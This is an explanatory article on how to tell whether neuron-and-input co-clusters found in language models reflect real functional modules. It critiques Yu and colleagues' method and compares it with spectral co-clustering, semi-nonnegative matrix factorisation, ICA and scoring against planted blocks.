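# How to tell whether neuron-and-input co-clusters in language models are real structure

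## What a neuron-and-input co-cluster is and what would make it real

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its many layers contains a feed-forward network, or MLP. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

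Training sets the weights of a language model's neurons without assigning them functions, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each neuron contributes. One family of methods simultaneously divides the neurons and a collection of inputs into matching groups, without using labels. If some neurons respond strongly together to a batch of programming questions, the two groups become a candidate "programming module". The module may be real structure in the model, or it may be a by-product of the grouping method, the choice of inputs, or the name researchers gave it afterwards.

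### From activations to blocks

Co-clustering starts from the activation matrix, a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. An input is usually a prompt of many tokens, so a neuron's activations on it must be reduced to a single number. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, take the absolute value of the activation at each token and average over the prompt. They also standardise each neuron over all inputs (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation), so that neurons with large activations everywhere do not dominate. Taking absolute values treats a strongly negative activation the same as a strongly positive one, and averaging nearly erases a neuron's response to a single word in a long prompt.

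The following invented matrix has six neurons and six prompts, with activations on a scale from 0 to 9 for ease of reading.

| | Sonnet | Python function | SQL query | Song lyric | Short story | JavaScript loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Neuron 5 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
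| Neuron 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Moving whole rows and whole columns, without changing any number, gives this:

| | Python function | SQL query | JavaScript loop | Sonnet | Song lyric | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
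| Neuron 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Two blocks of high values now lie along the diagonal. The values average 7.9 inside them and 1.4 outside. Each block is a co-cluster (biologists usually say bicluster), which is a set of neurons and a set of inputs chosen because the neurons behave alike on those inputs. The block mean is the average standardised activation inside a co-cluster, or over all the co-clusters of a partition. Calling a co-cluster a module adds the claim that its neurons form a functional unit of the model.

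Published results look much the same. Yu and colleagues divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, into ten groups, each matched with a group of prompts, and plotted the average activation of every neuron group on every prompt group. The plot has a bright diagonal, which they call "clear visual evidence" of functionally separate modules. But their procedure moves neurons and prompts between groups to raise the averages on that diagonal, while keeping the groups similar in size. The bright diagonal is therefore stronger evidence that the search worked than that the model has separate modules.

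### Why sort the inputs as well

In the toy matrix, sorting the neurons alone would have found the same two groups, since neurons 1, 4 and 5 have similar activations on every input. Real data are rarely that simple. Suppose neurons 1 and 4 both have activation 8 on all three programming prompts, but on the sonnet, the lyric and the story neuron 1 has 9, 1 and 2 while neuron 4 has 1, 9 and 2. The correlation between their full rows is then about −0.03, so a method that compares full rows finds no relation between them. Co-clustering can still find that they match on the programming prompts, because it requires neurons to be similar only on the inputs inside the group.

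Choosing both neurons and prompts creates many more candidate blocks. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six neurons and 20 ways to choose three prompts, so even a matrix this small has 400 possible three-by-three blocks.

Biologists faced this problem first, in gene expression experiments. These measure how active thousands of genes are under different conditions, such as in healthy and cancerous tissue or at successive times in a biological process. The result is a matrix with genes as rows and conditions as columns, like a matrix of activations with neurons as rows and inputs as columns. Padilha and Campello (2017), in *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, explain why ordinary clustering works poorly on gene expression data. It compares genes over all conditions and puts every gene into exactly one cluster, but a gene can take part in several biological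 pathways, and each pathway may be active under only a few conditions.

In *Biclustering data analysis*, Castanho, Aidos and Madeira (2024) trace biclustering to John Hartigan's 1972 "direct clustering" method, which splits a matrix into smaller and more uniform blocks. Biclustering became popular in biology only after 2000, when Yizong Cheng and George Church applied their own algorithm to gene expression data. Their algorithm adds and removes rows and columns to make a block more coherent.

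In an early application to neural networks, *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons*, Lu and Ester (2019) grouped the neurons of a hidden layer together with data samples. They used attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the network's prediction. Later work uses activations instead. The idea, as Lu (2019) explains in a short summary of the same title, is that in a layer of 100 neurons, perhaps 20 serve to predict class A and another 20 to predict class B. Lu and Ester's groups were sparse, and samples in the same group had coherent features even though the method used no labels. The two also switched neurons off to see what changed (an ablation experiment) and concluded that the modules were critical for telling samples apart.

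Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, draw the parallel with biology, although they study attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), not neurons. Biologists identify gene modules as groups of genes whose expression rises and falls together. Wang and colleagues argue that the same "guilt-by-association" logic applies to networks, so components that respond in a coordinated way to changes in the data probably compute something together. Association is useful for finding candidate groups, but it is a poor way to confirm that their components compute something together.

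Checking a neuron-and-input co-cluster differs from checking a gene bicluster in two ways. A biologist can look up a bicluster's genes in a database such as the Gene Ontology, which records what genes are known to do, and calculate how unlikely their shared functions would be by chance. Neurons have no equally established reference. But a researcher can run a language model on as many new inputs as the budget allows and switch off any neuron exactly, while very little in a tissue sample is that easy to manipulate.

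Yu and colleagues' method also loses some of the advantages that led biologists to use co-clustering. It requires every neuron and every prompt to belong to exactly one module, as a simplification that captures each one's primary function. A neuron that contributes to both programming and mathematics therefore has to go to one of them, and a neuron that contributes to neither still gets a module. Padilha and Campello object to the same two restrictions in ordinary clustering.

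### Four claims behind the word "real"

Saying that a model has a real programming module can mean any of four things. Each is a stronger claim than the one before, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the block is stronger than those found in a null model, which is data or a network that lacks the claimed structure but keeps other stated properties. The researcher analyses the null model with the same procedure. This comparison is necessary because, as Castanho and colleagues note, fairly uniform blocks appear by chance in any data matrix, and a co-clustering method searches for the best of them. Few people would doubt the block in the toy matrix because its contrast is so large, but real contrasts are smaller. For the ten modules in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues report a block mean of 0.70 on the standardised scale, against 0.64 for K-means,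 a standard clustering method. That ranks the two methods, but whether 0.70 is high depends on what the same search would return from data without modules.

The next claim is that the block reappears on new data. Researchers call this stability, meaning how far the same modules reappear when the random seed, the inputs, the settings or the model change. A block can beat a null model without being stable. For example, if the three programming prompts all came from one textbook, three neurons might respond to its house style. The pattern would be in the matrix, and shuffling the numbers would destroy it, but it would not reappear with programming prompts from other sources.

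The third claim is that the block tracks the function named in its label. Researchers usually add labels late and from outside the method. Yu and colleagues, for example, infer theirs from language-model summaries of prompts that strongly activate a module. Such a label can be wrong because of a confound, a property such as prompt length or language that produces a co-cluster without the claimed function. The three programming prompts in the toy matrix presumably also contain the most brackets. Neurons that respond to brackets would give the same block, including on new programming prompts, so a stable block doesn't rule out the confound. This worry is plausible, because when Wang and colleagues mapped tokens by how a small model's attention heads affect their prediction, one of the most distinct structures consisted of spaces, line breaks and similar characters.

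*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a confound of this kind. Its main analysis found that tasks from the same cognitive domain engage overlapping neurons. But prompts from one domain also tend to resemble each other in meaning, which alone might explain the overlap. The researchers therefore measured the similarity of the prompts with several text embeddings, which represent words or sentences as lists of numbers. One was the table that the model, Qwen2.5-32B, uses to turn tokens into vectors before its first attention layer. The effect of domain persisted after they controlled for each measure, so similarity of meaning is an unlikely explanation, at least as far as those embeddings capture it. Length, difficulty and answer format would each need a separate control.

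The fourth and strongest claim is that the model uses the module to produce its output. Neurons can respond reliably to programming but have little effect on what the model writes, because later layers may not use their output or because other neurons perform the same function. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore score groups of neurons separately for their importance to the network's performance and for how coherently they respond to features of the input.

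Grouping units by which inputs drive them can give different results from grouping them by their effects. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded 21 whose accuracy was below 80 percent, and grouped the hidden units in each layer of the other 249 in eight ways. Four methods counted two units as similar if inputs drove them similarly, and the other four if the units had similar effects on the output or the training loss. The groupings agreed well within each set of four methods but little between the two sets, although the researchers had expected them to be broadly consistent. These networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the size of the disagreement may be different in language models. But an activation matrix records only how inputs drive units, and the experiment is a reason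 not to assume that units grouped from it also have similar effects.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence for the fourth claim. One group in Llama-3.1-8B has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Turning off these six neurons changes the model's prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The paper's groups come from attribution scores, not from co-clustering activations, but the same test would apply to any group of neurons.

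The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers then kept only the six, plus four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median was 0.053. The first result is evidence of necessity (the output changes when the module is removed), and the second is evidence of sufficiency (the output barely changes when only the module is kept in those six layers).

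A different check bears on each claim:

| Claim | What could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The block exceeds what a null model gives | The search picks the best of very many candidates | Run the same search on shuffled and simulated activations, and on untrained and altered networks |
| It returns on new data | Peculiarities of one input set or one run | Repeat with new inputs, seeds, settings and models |
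| It tracks the function in its label | A confound such as length, language or format | Use the label to predict responses to inputs that separate the function from the confound |
| The model uses it | Activity that has no effect on the output | Switch the neurons off, and compare with random neurons of the same number, layers and frequency of use |

A test of the method itself comes before all of these checks. It consists of running the method on data where the right answer is known, such as data with planted modules. If the method misses planted modules, its failure to find one in a language model is very weak evidence that the model has none.

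### What depends on the answer

A module that looks plausible is not much evidence of real structure by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, several common methods of explaining neural networks, including causal analyses, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

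How much proof a module needs depends on its use. Yu and colleagues fed the average activations of their ten modules in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to a simple classifier, which then identified the category of unseen prompts about 75 percent of the time. That use only requires the groups to be stable and informative; their names and whether the model relies on them hardly matter. A company that monitors a "cyberattack" module for signs of misuse also needs the third claim, that the name is accurate. If the neurons respond to long prompts full of code, the monitor will flag ordinary programmers and miss a short malicious request in plain English. An engineer who deletes the module to make the model safer needs the fourth claim, that the model relies on those neurons. If other neurons can do the same work, the model keeps the ability, and anyone who checks only whether the deleted neurons are silent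 will wrongly conclude that it is gone.

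## How co-clustering methods work and what they cannot help returning

A co-clustering method consists of a score, which rates any grouping of the neurons and inputs, and a search for a grouping with a high score. Both affect the result, so researchers can only interpret a module if they know what raises the score and which groupings the search can return. The method of Yu and colleagues covers all the neurons of a modern language model and is simple enough to follow in full.

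### The data behind the matrix

Yu and colleagues ran three Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on prompts from Infinity-Instruct, a large collection of instructions for language models. They kept only prompts that fitted exactly one of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They drew 1,200 prompts from each category, set aside 1,400 at random for testing, and used the other 7,000 to discover modules. The largest model has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, so its matrix has 530,432 rows and 7,000 columns.

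The search does not use the category labels, but the selection of prompts does. A request for a program that solves a physics problem fits at least two categories, so it is missing from the data. Separate modules are probably easier to find in prompts that each fit one category than in the mixed requests people send.

In these models a neuron's activation on a token is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The layer multiplies the activation by the neuron's output weights, so a neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing to the layer's output. Yu and colleagues give this as their reason for measuring the average size of the activation over a prompt.

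Standardising each neuron then removes much of that information. Suppose one neuron's average varies between 0.010 and 0.012 across the prompts, and another's between 1 and 3. After standardisation, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the search gives them equal weight. A high value in the matrix means that the neuron is more active than usual, not that it has a large effect on the output.

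The appendix misprints the formula for the matrix's standardised values as (A − σ)/σ, where A is the neuron's average on a prompt and σ is its standard deviation over all prompts. The formula must be (A − μ)/σ, because the surrounding text defines a mean μ and calls the result a z-score. Under the printed formula, a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would get values around 9 on every prompt and seem to belong in every cluster.

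### What the score rewards

A partition with K modules pairs K groups of neurons with K groups of prompts. Its score is the block mean multiplied by a measure of how even the modules are in size:

score = block mean × balance

balance = K / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_K)

Here n₁ is the number of neurons in the first module times the number of prompts in it, and so on for the other modules. The balance is the harmonic mean of these block sizes, so a single small block lowers it a lot. If a matrix of six neurons and six prompts splits into two blocks of three by three, the balance is 9. If it splits into one block of five by five and one of one by one, the balance is 1.9, although the average block is larger. Yu and colleagues added this term because maximising the block mean alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

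The balance term strongly influences the result. For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, the balance cannot exceed 37.1 million, its value when all blocks are the same size. The search reached 35.9 million, so the ten modules must be fairly similar in size, with an average of about 53,000 neurons and 700 prompts. The score favours such partitions, though nothing suggests that a language model devotes similar numbers of neurons to each of its functions.

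The balance can also keep a neuron in one module even though it activates more strongly on another module's prompts. Suppose the block mean is 0.70, all modules have the same number of prompts, and the programming module already has 10 percent more neurons than a writing module of average size. By the formula, moving a neuron from writing to programming raises the score only if its standardised activation is at least about 0.12 higher on the programming prompts than on the writing prompts.

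### How the search proceeds

With ten modules there are 10 to the power of 537,432 ways to label the neurons and prompts, far too many to compare. Yu and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes the best single move available at each point:

1. Start from any partition, either a random one or the result of an ordinary clustering method such as k-means.
2. Take one neuron, calculate the score with that neuron in each of the K modules, and move it to the module that gives the highest. Continue through all the neurons, each time using the partition as the previous moves left it.
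3. Hold the neurons fixed and go through the prompts in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

Suppose that, on the toy matrix from the previous section, the search has so far put neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5 with the three programming prompts, and neurons 3 and 6 with the three writing prompts. If we skip standardisation to keep the numbers simple, the block mean is 6.83 and the balance is 8, which gives a score of 54.7. Moving neuron 2 to the writing module raises the block mean to 7.94, the balance to 9 and the score to 71.5, so the search makes the move.

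The search stops when no single move would raise the score. Moving many neurons and prompts together might still raise it, and a different starting partition or order of neurons can lead to a different end point. Yu and colleagues call the final partition "stable", but they mean only that the search has stopped, not that another run would find the same modules.

### What Yu and colleagues found

They compared their method with five others. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules. Scores and balances are in millions, and the last column shows how often the earlier classifier, a logistic regression, identified a held-out prompt's category from the ten module averages.

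| Method | Score | Block mean | Balance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 25.2 | 0.702 | 35.9 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 0.522 | 32.3 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 13.1 | 0.639 | 20.6 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 12.5 | 0.624 | 20.1 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 9.8 | 0.518 | 18.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 0.384 | 3.4 | 61.4% |

Their method scores nearly twice as high as k-means, mostly because its balance is 74 percent higher, while its blocks are only 10 percent stronger. None of the other five methods tries to maximise this score, so their lower scores are expected. When the search starts from a k-means partition, it cannot end below the k-means score, because it only makes moves that raise the score.

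The block means also come from the same 7,000 prompts that the search used to form the modules, and they rise with the number of modules. Yu and colleagues' method reached 0.445 with five modules, 0.702 with ten, 0.870 with fifteen and 1.008 with twenty. K-means shows the same trend. A researcher therefore can't compare block means between partitions with different numbers of modules, or use the highest block mean to choose the number of modules.

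The accuracies are better evidence because they come from prompts that were not used to form the groups. Yu and colleagues' neuron groups gave the most accurate classifier in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four numbers of modules and two kinds of classifier. The margins were often small. In the table, their classifier got about 65 more of the 1,400 test prompts right than the k-means classifier did, and 28 more than the one based on mini-batch k-means, a faster variant. Agglomerative clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, also gave a more accurate classifier than k-means despite its much weaker blocks, so a high block mean is apparently not a reliable sign of informative groups.

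A classifier can also learn from groups that are not modules. It receives ten numbers per prompt and 7,000 labelled examples, and can give each number any weight for each category, so it doesn't require a programming module that responds mainly to programming. Ten random groups of 53,000 neurons would also produce ten numbers per prompt, and the classifier could probably extract some information about the category from them. Without a comparison to random groups, it is hard to say how much of the 75.4 percent depends on the search.

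Yu and colleagues also found that prompts from the same category had similar patterns of activity across the ten neuron groups, and that linguistics and translation weakly resembled each other (an average cosine similarity of 0.168, where 1 means identical direction). In the 3-billion-parameter model, neurons in the algorithmic programming module were most numerous in layer 23, those for mathematics and physics in layers 15 and 32, and those for role-playing in layer 26. The modules for information retrieval and direct queries peaked in the first two layers, and Yu and colleagues conclude that such simple functions need only early processing. But the method must assign every neuron in those layers to a module, so a peak there may only show which module fit those neurons best. Some of the module names also describe a prompt's length or language more than a function.

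### Answers the design rules out

If a researcher sets the number of modules to ten, this method returns ten, even if the model has four or none. It also assigns every neuron to a module, even if half of them belong to none. Other methods can leave some data out. For example, Shilov and colleagues group neurons by attribution scores and report that their groups leave many prompts unexplained.

The method assigns every neuron and prompt to exactly one module, so the modules are also separate by definition. This makes it a poor way to find out whether functions are separate. It can still give a reasonable first map, and Yu and colleagues suggest looking for further memberships afterwards.

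The bright diagonal in the heat map of average activations follows partly from the arithmetic. Standardisation gives each neuron an average of zero over all prompts, so its average must be above zero on at least one prompt group unless it is exactly zero on all of them. The search tends to put the neuron with the group where its average is highest, so the diagonal comes out positive even for random numbers. High values on the diagonal in turn force low values in the other cells. With ten prompt groups of equal size and 0.70 on the diagonal, the other cells must average about −0.08. Yu and colleagues instead read these pale cells as "minimal interactions between non-corresponding groups".

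A similar problem affects the hierarchy they report. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a large programming module at ten modules is replaced at twenty by more specialised ones, including one for code analysis and debugging and one for software and system programming. Writing likewise divides into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy among the model's neurons. But twenty modules have an average of 350 prompts each, and the discovery set has about 1,000 coding prompts. Keeping those in one module would lower the balance, so the search favours splitting them whether or not the neurons form a hierarchy. Where it splits them may still be informative if the same divisions appear in repeated runs.

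The modules may still be real, but the paper has no result that would show whether they are. Yu and colleagues report no run on shuffled data or on an untrained network, no comparison with a random partition, no measure of agreement between runs with different seeds, and no ablation.

### Spectral co-clustering

Other methods have different built-in answers. Spectral co-clustering, one of the rivals in the table, comes from text analysis. *Co-clustering documents and words using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) treats words and documents as points in a network and links each word to the documents that contain it. Each link has a weight, such as the number of times the word occurs in the document. A good co-clustering cuts the network into pieces with little weight on the links between them.

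Dhillon observed that groups of documents determine groups of words, since each word can join the group of documents it is most strongly linked to, and vice versa. This suggests alternating between the two, which is the basis of Yu and colleagues' search. Dhillon considered simply minimizing the weight of severed links too naive because it typically produces very uneven clusters. In the extreme case, putting everything in one cluster severs no links. The remedy was to divide the weight of the severed links by the total weight of the links attached to each piece, which penalizes splitting off a tiny piece.

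Finding the best cut of this kind is computationally intractable for large networks, but linear algebra gives an approximation. With neurons in place of words and prompts in place of documents, the steps are:

1. Add up each row and each column of the matrix. Divide every entry by the square root of its row total and the square root of its column total.
2. Compute the singular vectors of the scaled matrix, which are paired patterns over its rows and columns, ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. Discard the first pair, which reflects only the totals, and keep the next few (four pairs for ten clusters).
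3. Use these vectors, rescaled by the same square roots, as coordinates. Every neuron and every prompt now has a position in the same space.
4. Run k-means on all the positions together, so that a cluster can contain both neurons and prompts.

The method can work very well when the groups are distinct. Dhillon mixed 1,033 medical abstracts with 1,400 abstracts on aeronautics, and the method put all but seven in the right cluster. It did worse on a collection of 2,340 news articles in six categories of very different sizes, from 1,384 articles on entertainment to 60 on technology. When set to produce six clusters, the method returned six, but they did not match the categories. It divided the entertainment articles among several clusters and put 57 of the technology articles in a cluster with business, politics and more entertainment.

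Spectral co-clustering needs non-negative numbers, because the weight of a link cannot be less than zero. A standardised activation matrix breaks this rule, and because each neuron's values add up to exactly zero, the first step would divide by zero. The method needs positive activations, such as the averages before standardisation. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this, so their result of 0.522 is weak evidence about how well spectral co-clustering works on neurons.

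It also has to put each row and column in exactly one cluster, as their method does. The *Biclustering* chapter of the user guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, contrasts the resulting diagonal layout with a checkerboard, where every group of rows meets every group of columns in a block with its own typical value. One group of neurons could then have high values for programming and mathematics, moderate values for science and low values for poetry, and there could be more groups of prompts than groups of neurons. A diagonal method applied to a model organised this way will still return diagonal blocks.

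### Matrix factorisation

Allowing partial membership is another way round the restriction. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activation matrix A by the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z gives one feature's weights, one per neuron, which can be positive or negative. The matching row of Y gives the strength of that feature in each input, which cannot be negative. The column and row form a soft co-cluster, meaning that neurons and inputs can belong to it to different degrees. If a neuron has weight 6 in a programming feature and 4 in a mathematics feature, and an input contains the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.5, the neuron's predicted activation on that input is 6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 8.

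Shafran and colleagues worked on one layer at a time and used individual tokens as inputs, which preserves responses to single words that averaging over a prompt would blur. They chose the number of features, between 100 and 400, and filled the matrices Z and Y with random values. The algorithm then adjusts Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared difference between A and ZY. It also keeps a fixed percentage of each feature's weights, the largest ones, and sets the rest to zero.

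Shafran and colleagues found that in GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. They amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large while the model continued the words "I think that". Amplifying the core raised the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) for all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the logit for Thursday by 4.5 and lowered it for most other days. A strict partition, which allows each neuron only one module, could return one module for all seven days or a separate module for each day, but it couldn't represent both levels at once.

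They also tested whether features respond to what their descriptions name. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, described each feature from the inputs that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, more than 75 percent of the features responded more strongly to the sentences with the concept. With arbitrary descriptions, about half would presumably do so, so the result is good evidence for most of the features but not for each one.

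Some properties of the factorisation's output come from the method, whatever the model. Any matrix has an approximation of this form, and allowing more features never makes the best approximation worse, so a close fit is not evidence that the features are units of the model. The features always use few neurons because the algorithm deletes the other weights. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so an input can only add a feature or leave it out. If a model represents two concepts as opposite ends of one scale, the method may therefore return two features.

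### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, also gives every neuron a graded membership, but it makes a stronger assumption about where the activity comes from. Neuroscientists use it on brain scans to find networks of regions that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's activity over a text like the signal from a brain scanner. The paper's "neurons" are the outputs of the MLPs, not their hidden units. The smallest GPT-2 has 9,216 of these outputs and 36,864 hidden units.

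ICA assumes that each recorded signal is a weighted sum of hidden, statistically independent source signals. This is written X = AS, where X holds the recorded signals, S the sources and A the weights. The algorithm first centres the recorded signals and transforms them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then searches for combinations whose values are distributed as little like a bell curve as possible, because a mixture of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves. Finally, it calculates the weights from the sources it has found. Liu and colleagues set small weights to zero and called the remaining neurons a functional network.

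Versions of ICA differ in what has to be independent. In Liu and colleagues' version, the networks' activity over the course of a text has to be independent. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) and *FNF* (2026), which compares networks to tell model families apart, use spatial ICA instead. In spatial ICA, the networks are the sources, so their patterns across the neurons have to be independent. Two researchers who both report "ICA networks" may therefore have looked for different things.

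Neither assumption is obviously true of language models. A text about programming often contains mathematics, so the networks for the two would not be independent over time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that classical ICA assumes as many sources as recorded signals, whereas researchers expect a model to have more features than signals. It also cites newer work by Liu and Han in which ICA performed about as well as sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for extracting features from activations. The method can evidently be useful even if its assumptions hold only roughly.

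To see whether networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten components from a joint analysis of many texts and used them as templates. They then analysed further texts one at a time and counted a network as matching a template when the neurons they shared made up more than 20 percent of all the distinct neurons in the two. Two networks of 30 neurons each would need at least 11 in common to match. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold because networks above it look reasonably similar to the eye, not because chance would rarely produce that much overlap.

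GPT-2 gave many matches, including 208 between one template and the networks from 100 Wikipedia texts, so some texts must have matched that template several times. ChatGLM3-6B, a larger model, gave only 19 matches across all ten templates and four kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. That may be right, but they would then count both frequent and rare matches as consistent with functional networks.

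ICA also returns as many components as the user requests. *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging* (Hyvärinen, 2011) pointed out that ICA does not indicate which ones are reliable. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) noted that there were still hardly any methods for testing whether a component is statistically significant, although brain researchers increasingly used ICA.

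Liu and colleagues found that the components can differ greatly in how much they affect the model's performance. They switched off GPT-2's ten networks one at a time while the model sorted news articles by topic, a task on which it normally scored 86.1 percent. Accuracy fell to 57.5 percent without one network of 36 neurons, but only to 85.4 percent without another of 37. Switching off any one of four networks lowered accuracy by more than 15 percentage points, while switching off any of the other six lowered it by less than 2.5. Those six may matter for other tasks, but nothing in the ICA output distinguished them from the four.

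## Checking the method on modules that are already known

Before researchers interpret the blocks that a co-clustering method returns, they can run it on data whose block structure they already know and measure how much of that structure it recovers.

When the right answer isn't known, researchers have to rely on internal measures, which rate a block only by the numbers inside it. *Biclustering fMRI time series* (Castanho, Aidos and Madeira, 2022) used these measures to compare seven biclustering and three clustering algorithms on brain scans. Algorithms that search exhaustively gave the most uniform blocks, but nobody could check whether those blocks were the true ones.

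Internal measures also favour some patterns over others, as Pontes, Giráldez and Aguilar-Ruiz (2015) explain in *Quality Measures for Gene Expression Biclusters*. Only blocks whose values are all alike score well on variance. On the mean squared residue, which Cheng and Church's algorithm minimises, blocks whose rows rise and fall by the same amount also score well. If two neurons have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 on three prompts, the residue is 0, the best possible score. If they have 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6, it is 0.17, even though the second neuron is twice as active as the first on every prompt. A method can therefore do well on an internal measure because it looks for the pattern that scores well on it.

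### How to score an answer

Suppose a researcher plants two modules in a matrix of ten neurons and ten prompts. Module A consists of neurons 1 to 4 and prompts 1 to 4, and module B consists of neurons 5 to 8 and prompts 5 to 8. Each covers 16 of the 100 cells. The last two neurons and the last two prompts belong to neither.

The usual way to compare a found block with a planted one is the Jaccard index, which is the number of cells in both blocks divided by the number in at least one. If a method finds module A but leaves out its fourth prompt, the index is 12/16, or 0.75. Horta and Campello, in *Similarity Measures for Comparing Biclusterings*, review 14 scores for whole sets of blocks, including these:

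- Recovery takes each planted module, finds its highest Jaccard index with any found block, and averages the results. It falls when the method misses modules.
- Relevance does the same starting from the found blocks. It falls when the method returns blocks that match nothing.
- Clustering error pairs each found block with at most one planted module, so that the pairs share as many cells as possible. It then divides the shared cells by all the cells that either set of blocks covers, and counts a cell repeatedly if several blocks of one set cover it. Despite the name, 1 is a perfect result in this version.

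Here is how five possible answers would score:

| The method returns | Recovery | Relevance | Clustering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A three times | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| A, B and two noise blocks of 4 cells each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A, B and two noise blocks of 10 cells each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A and B, each with one extra neuron and one extra prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

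A method that misses half of the modules can still get a perfect relevance score, and a method can raise its recovery score by returning many blocks. Neither score changes when the noise blocks grow from 4 cells to 10, and Horta and Campello found that most of the scores they reviewed have this weakness.

The last row matters for methods like Yu and colleagues', which assign every neuron and prompt to a module. If a researcher requests two modules, such a method has to put the spare neurons and prompts in them, so it cannot score 1 on this matrix however well it works.

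When the right answer also covers the whole matrix, the adjusted Rand index is a better choice. It measures the agreement between two partitions, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. *Comparing high-dimensional partitions with the Co-clustering Adjusted Rand Index* (Robert, Vasseur and Brault, 2021) extends it from rows to cells. In one of the paper's examples, two partitions of a five-by-six matrix put half of the cells in matching blocks, but the extended index is only 0.25.

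### Seventeen algorithms on planted blocks

Biologists have used planted blocks for years. Padilha and Campello tested 17 algorithms on 4,080 synthetic datasets and 62 real ones. Their basic synthetic matrix had 500 rows and 200 columns, with a planted block of 50 rows and 50 columns. The background was random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first tests varied the pattern inside the block. In a "constant" block every value was 0, in an "upregulated" block every value was 5, and in three others the rows differed by a fixed amount, a fixed factor or both. A sixth pattern, called plaid, combined row and column effects in another way. An algorithm counted as recovering a pattern if it reached 0.8 on either the clustering error or a second score that Horta and Campello recommend.

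Of the 15 algorithms in this test, 12 recovered only one of the six patterns and two recovered two. CPB recovered the most, four, because it groups rows by their correlation and the rows in all four patterns are perfectly correlated compared with the background. Cheng and Church's algorithm found the constant blocks but missed the upregulated ones, although every value in those is also the same. An upregulated block would have met the algorithm's scoring criterion, but a row with some very high values looks irregular until the search has narrowed down the columns, and the algorithm removes such rows early on.

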